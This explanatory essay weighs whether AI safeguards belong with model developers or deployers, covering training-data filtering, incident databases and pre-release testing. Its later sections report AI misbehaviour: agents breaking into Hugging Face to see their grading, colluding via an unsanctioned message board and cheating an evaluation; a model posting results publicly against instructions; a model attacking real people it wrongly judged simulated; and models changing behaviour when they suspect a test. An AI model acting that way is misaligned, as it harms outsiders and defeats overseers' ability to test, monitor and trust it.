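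In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of filtering hazardous biology out of a language model's training data. They used another language model to draw up a list of warning terms from 24,453 documents in a dataset on hazardous biology. Their software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the main training set. In the stricter version, the researchers removed everything flagged. In the milder version, they used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as the training.

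O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some of them on filtered data. Acting as attackers, they then retrained the filtered models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps, using 300 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The filtered models still resisted acquiring the knowledge, as measured by multiple-choice questions on harmless biology related to such threats. Attackers could undo earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, within several hundred steps. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

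This is good evidence that a developer can build a durable safeguard into an open-weight model at little extra cost. No one further down the chain could do the same without training a new model. But the filtered models could still use dangerous facts supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, so an application builder who connects such a model to the web may restore the knowledge that the developer left out. A second technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with that problem, but no defence the team tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with looking things up. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering needs other layers of defence.

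Moonshot provided a commercial test in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot then measured how often several models could exploit real software flaws.

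| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Even so, the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The score would have risen by 57 points without the removal, which reduced that gain by fewer than 10 points.

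One likely reason is that O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. Leaving material out of that later stage would not erase what K3 had already learned. Hacking may also be harder to leave out than facts about viruses, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing one, and Moonshot wanted a model that was good at programming.

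The model's remaining ability matters more if it complies with attackers' requests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not block attempts to develop attacks. If K3.1 Pro is similarly compliant, attackers are limited mainly by the 19 percent of tasks it cannot do.

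DeepSeek's score points to a weakness in relying on any one developer. A criminal put off by Moonshot's changes could download a rival model that does better on the same test. Developers therefore face the same weakest-product problem that made it so hard for 100 application builders to keep an attacker out. Supporters of the developer-first view can reply that few companies train models this capable, so regulators would have far fewer firms to supervise than if they had to inspect every deployer. That advantage depends on regulators being able to supervise all of those companies, including ones in other countries.

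### Why supporters want legislation

A developer that removes hacking skills from its models may lose customers to one that does not, while most of the benefit goes to people who are customers of neither. Saeri and colleagues therefore doubt that voluntary action will be enough. Peter Slattery, one of the study's researchers, says in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that laboratories and governments have limited incentives to slow down or invest enough in safety, and that laws and treaties may become necessary. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study's findings, argues that enforced rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, since rivals would have to be careful too.

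Competition can also weaken regulators. Saeri and colleagues warn that developers under competitive pressure may lobby for looser rules or offer self-regulation instead, so developers and regulators, the two groups their experts trusted most, could fail together. Rules also need careful design because, in theory, a weak or badly placed rule can make products less safe.

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals aimed at the most advanced models, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not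 set binding federal safety standards for developers. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. It would also let the government require limits on how quickly models' capabilities grow.

All three bills follow the developer-first reasoning by focusing on the few companies that train the most capable models. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would also let a regulator stop a dangerous model before anyone could download it. For an open-weight model, that would be the regulator's best opportunity, because a later order could not recall copies already downloaded. A requirement to publish test results or report incidents would come too late to prevent the first download.

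### Sound models in risky uses

Critics reply that a rule about models does little when a reasonable model is used badly. A regulator who tested the model before release would probably have passed the paracetamol answer, because the danger came from later choices by the builder and the pharmacy. Some go further and deny that safety is a property of a model.

The same problem arises in offices. An employer could ask a sound model to reject every applicant with a two-year gap in their work history. The model might follow the instruction perfectly and still shut out many people who had been ill or stayed at home with children. The developer could not correct this by making the model more accurate, because the fault is in the employer's rule.

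The Delphi study's rankings suggest that the argument from grave harms leaves out much of what worries the study's experts. "Overreliance and unsafe use", the category closest to the pharmacy case, ranked 20th out of 24 for severity but eighth when participants chose the risks that most concerned them. A duty designed around weapons and large cyberattacks could be well justified but do little to protect the pharmacy's customer.

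Developers can prevent some risky uses by training a model to ask questions or by banning certain applications in a licence. They have trouble checking whether a customer follows the licence, especially once the customer has downloaded the model. Holding them responsible for every use might also lead them to restrict models too heavily, which was the expert's point about blunt knives. A developer that expected to pay for each overdose might train its model to refuse all questions about doses. A pharmacy that had connected its agent to past orders and kept a pharmacist on duty would then lose a useful tool, and its customers might look up the dose on a website that doesn't take their other medicines into account.

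## The case for placing the main defences where AI is used

A developer that trains its model to refuse every question about doses protects one customer but turns away many others. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers will keep facing this trade-off, because a model often lacks the information needed to tell a harmful request from an ordinary one. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output.

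### The link in the email

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful web page or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails for a particular person. A criminal might ask a chatbot to write an email telling an accountant that a project deadline is today and that she must click a link for the details. A real colleague might send her the same message. The danger is in the page behind the link, which the criminal never shows to the model.

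The developer can train the model to refuse to write emails of this kind, but that would take a useful tool away from marketing teams and busy colleagues as well as criminals. More training does not help, because the request lacks the information needed to tell these users apart. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this problem from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its rules. Developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, but that would not stop a model from writing the criminal's email, because writing it breaks none of the model's rules.

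They see the same pattern in disinformation. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading information on social media had 50 times the effect of false information. A propagandist could therefore ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later. They also give the example of biological weapons, where most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary synthetic biology, so a model that could never help him would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

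An email filter can check the link, which the model can't do. Security companies have spent a couple of decades improving email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, and these tools can stop a message whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Exceptions to the rule

The essay allows a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model can refuse to make them without knowing the context. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual sexual images of adults as another exception, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person consented. They corrected the essay and added that refusing to make any nude images is still a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

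That correction weakens the general claim. If a developer can sensibly refuse a whole category of requests without knowing the context, missing context does not rule out a safeguard inside the model. The developer has to weigh the harm that refusing would prevent against the legitimate uses it would block. Refusing all requests for emails would block an enormous number of legitimate uses, while refusing step-by-step instructions for making a virus more contagious would probably block few.

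The argument is also narrower than the essay's title suggests. It mainly concerns misuse, including students cheating on homework. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and they set aside people's reliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they say studying the model makes sense. The pharmacy customer who asked about paracetamol doesn't fit either group neatly. Nobody misused the agent, and its answer matched the packet, but the danger came from missing context because the agent had no information about her cold remedy.

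### Four recommendations and an open question

The first of the essay's four recommendations is to put the main defences outside the model. The second is to judge a model by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. By that test, Narayanan and Kapoor considered the risk from open models in 2024 low for finding software flaws automatically but substantial for sexual images made without consent.

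The last two recommendations concern red teaming, in which testers attack a system to discover how it could cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor say any model can be misused, so red teams should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, rather than test whether misuse is possible. They want outsiders to lead this work because developers have a reason not to search thoroughly. If a developer built the best hacking tool it could from its own model, it might find a danger it couldn't remove, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

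The essay does not settle who should pay when misuse succeeds. If safety were a property of models, a company would be liable only when its model's guarantees failed. Narayanan and Kapoor say that without such guarantees, the question of responsibility is "extremely messy". They believe that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of harmful uses because they profit from beneficial ones, but that the law has no tool to enforce this duty. Downstream defences also place a burden on everyone else. People who watch the news, for example, can no longer assume that a realistic video is authentic.

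As a first step, proponents of this approach would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it. Reviewing an account afterwards is easier than judging a single request, because an investigator can read hundreds of requests together and may already have evidence of an attack. But the company that hosts a model is often its developer, so the proposal often moves a safeguard out of the model while leaving it with the same company. The claim that safety is not a model property therefore doesn't settle which organisation should be responsible for the safeguard.

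### From email filters to resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They divided the phishing attack into separate tasks, such as scanning social media, choosing targets, writing messages and using stolen passwords. A model performing one of these tasks may lack the context to detect the attack, because only the attacker's program connects them. They also placed the main defence against misaligned AI downstream, in measures such as better protection for critical infrastructure. However, they gave developers and deployers joint primary responsibility for accidents, which is close to the shared view.

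Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* adds a practical reason to place defences where AI is used. Safeguards on hosted models work modestly well, but skilled users can switch to open models whose behaviour nobody constrains.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that policy should aim for resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They defended this position in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic biology products, governments to track access to dangerous materials, and security experts to use AI to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids. They argue that restricting a model's release gives defenders a few months at most, because freely available models are only months behind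 the best closed ones.

They also explain why governments have done little of this. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a restriction on AI companies may need only a decision by the executive, and it places the burden on the firms that created the risk. This is a serious problem for their own plan, because a sound policy does not protect a hospital that never receives the money for better security. While hospitals wait for that money, a few months' delay in a model's release may be worth having.

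Kapoor and Narayanan changed their view in one respect after events in the summer of 2026. OpenAI agents taking part in a security test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now say AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and that policymakers should make this clear. This partly answers the question they left open in 2024, though a company's liability for its own agents is a simpler matter than its liability for a customer's phishing campaign.

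They have also become less confident that defenders will keep up with attackers. In 2024 they rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, but they now think it plausible that more capable agents will tip the balance towards attackers. They still expect extra investment to bring more benefit in controlling agents than in aligning them. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI's development, rejects that priority in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes that control can reduce the risk sufficiently without alignment.

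### The same robot in two buildings

Safety engineers also insist on assessing systems in context, though they have traditionally worried more about accidents than about criminals. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish downstream safety, which assesses a system in the setting where it will operate, from upstream safety, which assesses a model's abilities, such as whether it can explain how to make a bomb, without reference to a particular application. Developers of general-purpose models usually take the upstream approach.

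For example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people at risk are mainly maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same action can be a nuisance in one place and a disaster in another. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot spilling water in a laboratory or in the home of someone who needs assistance.

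Engineers have tried to assess parts without knowing where they will be used. Car safety standards call such a part a "safety element out of context". One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor that a carmaker could fit to every wheel, to the rear wheels only, or in other combinations. Covering all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, which makes any general certificate of its safety hard to believe.

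McDermid and colleagues note that jailbreak attempts may succeed tens of percent of the time, while engineers of dangerous machinery may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours. They say the acceptable failure rate depends on how the model is used. A model that fails one time in five might be tolerable for suggesting birthday messages but unacceptable for setting the dose on a syringe pump.

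At the pharmacy, their method would start with the hazard, a customer taking too much paracetamol, and work back through its possible causes. Engineers do this using prompt words such as "omission". Here, someone using that word would ask what happens if the agent fails to mention other medicines, and the builder might then connect the agent to past orders before it goes live.

This approach still depends on developers. McDermid and colleagues concede that established methods cannot analyse general-purpose models properly, and that there are too many applications for engineers to do the work by hand. They want developers' tests to show how models tend to fail, so that engineers can apply those findings to a particular setting. They would divide regulators' work in a similar way. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, for example, would oversee AI that plans voyages, while a national AI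 regulator would share its knowledge of models and watch for dangers across sectors. Their position therefore supports judging safety where AI is used, with evidence from both developers and deployers.

### Security under the name of safety

In *The Conscience Fallacy* (November 2026), Singhal argued that much of what developers call safety is really security. He defines security as enforcing a boundary set by a system's owner, and safety as keeping risk in the whole system to a level that society will tolerate. Under their safety frameworks, developers set limits for their own models and check whether the models stay within them. A developer could fully satisfy its framework while people come to harm through a product built on its model.

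Singhal uses guns to illustrate the difference between security and safety. Locking a gun in a safe that only its owner can open makes it secure, but a safe society is one in which people do not shoot one another, and that depends on laws, training and social norms rather than on the lock.

The fallacy in his title is the belief that a system is safe because its developer has trained the model to judge right from wrong. Such a model can refuse misuse it recognises in a request. But it has only the information it receives, so it cannot independently check a deployer's purpose or what other software will do with its output.

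One objection is that developers' frameworks already consider how people will use their models. Singhal accepts that a model's abilities are a reasonable place to start, but in his view the problem is that the developer chooses which risks to consider, sets the thresholds and then decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. He also accepts that safeguards inside models are necessary, and leaves open how well they work. His paper gives a reason to distrust a developer's claim that its model is "safe", but no evidence that an email filter prevents more harm than a model's refusal.

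Most of his remedies apply to developers. He would regulate training data and make developers show how they build their models. A developer that kept its methods secret would have to prove that its model did not cause a reported harm. Someone who accepts his diagnosis could reasonably favour a heavier duty on developers.

### Regulating uses

Some investors want lawmakers to regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. Perault (2025) makes this case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He argues that rules on building models favour large companies, which can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, over start-ups that can't. Laws against fraud and discrimination already apply when the offender uses AI. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and legislators don't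 write special rules for making hammers. Instead of regulating development, Perault would give prosecutors technical training and resources.

The firm restated its position in January 2026. The notes to a16z's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?* add that uncertain rules discourage companies from releasing open models and push American builders towards Chinese ones. The firm invests in technology start-ups, so it has a financial interest in the outcome, but others share its view. Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* names Narayanan and Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, as people who would regulate applications rather than the technology.

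Narayanan and Kapoor want public spending on defences and transparency requirements for developers, whereas Perault relies mainly on enforcing existing law. Enforcement can work well against a bank or a pharmacy, which has an address and a reputation, but it is much weaker against an anonymous hacker abroad and comes too late for the victims of an engineered virus. The comparison with a hammer also fails for a hosted model, because the model's developer can watch its customers and close their accounts, which a toolmaker cannot do. Rules that apply only where AI is used may give developers less reason to invest in safety.

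A newer reply is that some harm happens before a model has any outside users. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents that summer occurred during research and testing. Breaking into computers is already illegal, as a defender of Perault's policy could point out, but the policy would not require a company to secure a dangerous experiment before starting it. MacCarthy and Beier want legislators to add that requirement.

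### Sometimes a model property

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024). He argues that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others in the product or its setting. He says that finding the right place takes skill and care, and that blanket statements excluding one or the other do not help.

Narayanan and Kapoor already concede part of this in their exceptions, so the disagreement is largely about how often the model is the right place to act. To decide when it is, it helps to ask whether the request reveals the harm and whether someone has a good chance to stop it later.

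| Harm | Does the request reveal it? | Is there a good later chance to stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | Rarely | Yes, a filter can check the link |
| Sexual images of children | Usually | No, making the image is already a harm |
| Engineered virus | Sometimes | Only before its release, for instance when suppliers screen orders |
| Doubled paracetamol dose | No, unless the customer mentions the other medicine | Yes, if a pharmacist checks |

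For the virus, developers can also do something the phishing dilemma leaves out, which is to filter hazardous biology out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The model then does not have to judge anyone's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor generally oppose removing abilities with both good and bad uses, partly because defenders need them too. That objection is convincing for hacking, but less so for knowledge that very few people need in order to protect themselves.

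*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model to give as much help as it safely can, instead of either refusing or fully complying. For instance, the model might give general information without instructions that someone could act on. When a request's intent was unclear, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 9 percentage points higher for safety than OpenAI's earlier model o3. But *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), an evaluation of several models, found that keeping an answer general does not reliably make it safe. The technique also does little to prevent phishing, because the criminal wants only an ordinary email.

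### Agents that read more

The chatbots of 2024 often had little to go on beyond a typed request, but today's agents read files, browse websites and work from long histories. The argument from missing context is much weaker when a criminal wants the convenience of having one agent run a whole phishing campaign. That agent may collect the accountant's details, build a fake login page and write the message that links to it. The model then has the evidence that was missing from the original example, and a developer can train it to stop.

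A more careful criminal can divide the work by asking one agent for the email and another for the page, then linking the two only in his own program. He can also lie, perhaps by claiming that the accountant's employer has ordered a security test. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) identifies this weakness in safety systems that infer context from the request itself, and proposes checking facts that are harder to fake, such as a user's identity or employer. A verified security firm could then get help that a stranger could not, although nobody can impose such a check on a downloaded model.

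Giving a model more information also creates risks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that it violates the security principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access it needs, and that it exposes more personal data to theft. If the pharmacy connected its agent to past orders, the agent could notice the cold remedy, but an attacker who tricked it might learn what other customers take. The builder can reduce that danger by letting the agent see only the current customer's medicines.

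A model that has the relevant facts may not act on them. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested 12 models on situations where new information made a normally safe action harmful. The models often took the usual action anyway, in many cases despite correctly predicting its consequences. This tendency was 17.4 percentage points greater in safety tasks than in tasks requiring only common sense. Supplying the missing context will therefore not always be enough, although these controlled tests do not measure how often deployed agents make the same mistake.

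Long histories can also cause misuse detectors to fail. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, describes Google DeepMind's work on probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. A standard probe trained on short texts missed 99 percent of attacks in long ones, while a redesigned probe, also not trained on long texts, missed 3 percent. A pharmacy that uses its model through an online service cannot install such a probe and would need the model's host to do it.

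## When harms arise, and whether tests before release could have caught them

The argument for sharing responsibility rests on the premise that many harms from AI arise during deployment, after a system's release. Public records of AI incidents seem to support this overwhelmingly. But a harm that appears in a pharmacy may have begun in a developer's training data. The choice between the three camps depends partly on how often that happens, and on whether a test could have found the fault before release.

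### What the incident records count

Specialists and members of the public voluntarily submit reports of harm involving AI to the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker uses a language model to classify these incidents. Its current version places almost all of them after deployment and 2 percent before it. One set of these classifications, on the database's website, lists 958 incidents after deployment, 22 before it and 8 that fit neither category.

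This lopsided result was almost inevitable, because the database collects harm to people and most people encounter an AI system only after its release. Similarly, nearly all road accidents happen after the car has left the factory, even those caused by brakes the factory fitted badly.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classified the causes of the 1,480 that had enough information. It placed 62 percent of these after deployment and 13 percent before it. The remaining 25 percent covered both periods or had no stated time.

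These percentages describe what authors chose to write about. If ten frameworks mention biased hiring software, it can count ten times, whether or not the software has harmed anyone. Slattery and colleagues did not measure how likely or severe the risks were, and they warn that too much attention to the period after deployment could hide threats from development. Pre-deployment risks make up a much larger share of their collection than of the incident tracker. This may be because authors are anticipating harms that have not happened yet, or because these harms happen inside companies, where journalists rarely see them.

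### Three roles in 9,001 incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger record and also tries to identify the organisations involved. It combines three public databases into a collection of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. About two-thirds came from an OECD monitor that groups news reports about the same event. Language models coded the incidents, and the main model agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100.

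The coding takes the roles of "deployer" and "provider" from the EU's AI Act and adds a third, the upstream provider, which supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. In the paracetamol case, the pharmacy is the deployer and the application builder is the provider, but the upstream provider is harder to identify. A coder would have to decide whether the component at fault was the developer's model or the builder's own set-up, which gave the agent no access to past orders.

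Two language models identified deployers less consistently than providers. In repeated checks, their agreement was 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers and 0.86 to 0.92 for providers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This may be because news reports name the well-known company that made a product more readily than the small firm that used it.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to see whether the companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused. They could do this for 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents. Counting upstream providers as well added only 53 incidents, but this figure is a poor guide to how often a model's developer differs from the company selling the product, because the comparison leaves out companies that did not file with the SEC. One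 of these, OpenAI, was linked to more incidents than any company in the comparison except Alphabet. The published dataset records the three roles separately, so another researcher could count how often they belong to different organisations.

Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7 percent) in their filings. They did not necessarily conceal the rest, since the filings exist to inform investors and may not need to include a harm that costs a large company nothing. Some companies may also have told other regulators privately. Under the AI Act, for example, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Still, with so few incidents reported in filings, outsiders seem to learn about them mainly from journalists, researchers and victims, who seldom have access to a developer's training records.

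Malicious use accounts for 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents, and for 1,706 of those the records list no organisation that provided or deployed the AI. These harms arise after release, for example when a criminal decides to use the AI for fraud. But they give little reason to assign deployers a larger share of responsibility, because the person using the AI is often an anonymous criminal who would ignore the duty.

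### One flaw, coded two ways

Speech recognition provides a clear example of a flaw that comes from training and appears in use. In a study included in Allmendinger and colleagues' collection, Stanford researchers ran recordings of Black and white speakers from five US cities through systems made by Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the systems got 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so the researchers traced it to the systems' acoustic models, which interpret sounds.

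An acoustic model learns from recordings during training, so the flaw was present before any customer bought the product, but a customer would have noticed it only when dictating a message. Coders will place the case after deployment if they go by when the harm appeared, and before deployment if they go by when its cause entered the system.

The tracker's definitions allow timing to mean either when the cause of a harm arose or when people were harmed. The AI Incident Database gives a vulnerability from a coding error as an example of a pre-deployment risk, although users might discover the error years later. Slattery and colleagues define timing by when a risk "occurs". The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the same categories as covering the stage that a harm "stems from". The tracker places 2 percent of incidents in the pre-deployment category,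 so it has evidently classified most cases by when people were harmed.

Allmendinger and colleagues also date incidents by when the harm began, if the records allow it. They instruct coders to ignore the release date and any flaw that nobody has exploited. The speech recognition case is therefore dated March 2020, and the Stanford researchers are listed as deployers because they were using systems already on the market. Their role was to discover the harm, which they did using about 20 hours of audio. The five companies could have run a similar test before selling their systems.

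The developer may still be the source of a fault that arises after release. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that providers can change an AI system's behaviour without notifying deployers. The pharmacy's agent could start giving worse answers because the developer updated the model the night before. The timing of a fault therefore does not establish who introduced it, as four cases show.

| Case | When the harm appears | When its cause enters | Who had the best chance to catch it first |
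|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition errors | In use | During training | The developer, by testing more speakers |
| Doubled paracetamol dose | In use | When the builder and pharmacy set up the agent | The builder or the pharmacy |
| Worse dose answers after an update | In use | When the developer changes a model already on sale | The developer, before sending out the update |
| Fraud with a deepfake video | In use | When a criminal decides to use the tool | The tool's provider, by limiting what it will make |

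All four harms occurred after deployment, but the cause of the speech recognition errors came before it. The cause of the paracetamol case could be placed in either period, because the builder set up the agent after the developer had released the model but before the pharmacy put the agent on its website.

### Missing incidents and unequal harms

A doubled dose would enter these databases only if someone linked the customer's illness to the chat and then told a journalist or submitted a report. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that their sources miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The records can also lag behind the harm. Among those that give both the date the harm began and the date under which a database lists it, the listed date is a median of 117 days later, and at least 485 days later in a quarter of cases.

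If a developer finds and fixes a dangerous fault before release, nobody is harmed and no incident enters the database. The records contain only the faults that earlier checks failed to stop, so they cannot be used to count the harms that checks prevented. Allmendinger and colleagues also exclude hazards, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. That is reasonable in a study of harm, but it removes many near misses during development.

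The headline figures also count each incident once, whatever the damage. Suppose 98 incidents after deployment cost $10,000 each and two before deployment cost $1 million each. The two before deployment would make up 2 percent of the incidents but about two-thirds of the money lost.

The MIT tracker does rate severity, but people find this hard to do consistently. In the pilot study described in its June 2026 update, two experts rated the severity of ten kinds of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When classifying causes, all the language models agreed with the experts' final verdicts more often than the two experts had first agreed with each other. But pre-deployment incidents make up 2 percent of the total, so a sample of ten would probably contain none, and the pilot provides little evidence of whether the models can recognise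 one.

### Behaviour that tests missed

A developer can test for a fault before release if it knows what to look for and can recreate the conditions that produce the fault. The companies could have found the speech recognition errors this way, since they needed only recordings of more speakers. To catch the paracetamol answer, the developer would have had to imagine a pharmacy agent with no access to past orders. The builder knew the agent lacked that access and could have tested a conversation with a customer already taking a cold remedy.

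Agents that work alone for hours or days are harder to test because some of their failures emerge only over a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company first tried on a small scale among its staff. The model behaved in ways that existing tests had not captured. In one case, staff had told it to share its results only on an internal messaging service, but it also posted them on a public website. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures seen in the trial. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole task, since each step could look acceptable on its own.

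OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier tasks with the new safeguards. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and that those they missed were of low severity, but it gives no rates. It also found that models scoring better on the new tests behaved more safely in later use. Although this is one company's account of its own work, it is useful evidence that a fixed set of tests can miss serious problems and that a developer can find some of them in a limited trial before customers are involved.

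The trial is also hard to classify. OpenAI calls it a deployment, but the AI Incident Database counts a system as deployed once end users, and not just its developers, have it. Supporters of the developer-first view could call the episode a success for checks before release, while supporters of shared responsibility could reply that OpenAI learned about the failures only by watching the model in use.

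### Models that suspect a test

Another weakness of tests of how a model chooses to behave is that the model may detect them and act differently. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness. It matters little for speech recognition, because a system that mishears a speaker will do so whether or not it is being tested. But it could mislead a developer who wants to know whether an agent will respect its limits when unobserved.

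Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tests advanced models before release. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend.

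A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so that figure does not mean that 96 percent of the results were wrong. The strength of the evidence also depends on how often the model considers this in ordinary use. If it did so in 96 percent of real conversations too, it would have no way of telling tests from real use, and developers could rely on the test results with more confidence. Good behaviour in a test would be much weaker evidence if the model hardly ever considered this outside tests.

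In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) says that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, or whether it changed for the better. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which this awareness shaped a substantive choice. It reported signs of this in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The 43 percent and AISI's 96 percent come from different tests and measure different things, so the difference between them is meaningless.

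OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced some tests of their behaviour, and that reasoning about being tested increased while the company was training o3 and newer models to be more capable. The worry is that a model will behave better in tests than after release.

But a model may also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations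 where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a test could make the same mistake after release. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, since it may show only that the model recognised the test. A failed test can therefore give a developer strong grounds to delay a release, while a pass gives a deployer weaker grounds to relax its own checks.

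Deployers cannot count on monitoring to catch what the tests missed. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI said on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored its staff's access to the long-running model. The statement covered one model in limited internal use. Earlier that month, other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and California is now suing the company over the attack.

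METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents ran in separate, closed-off environments but communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they found a general way to cheat on the evaluation. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the results.

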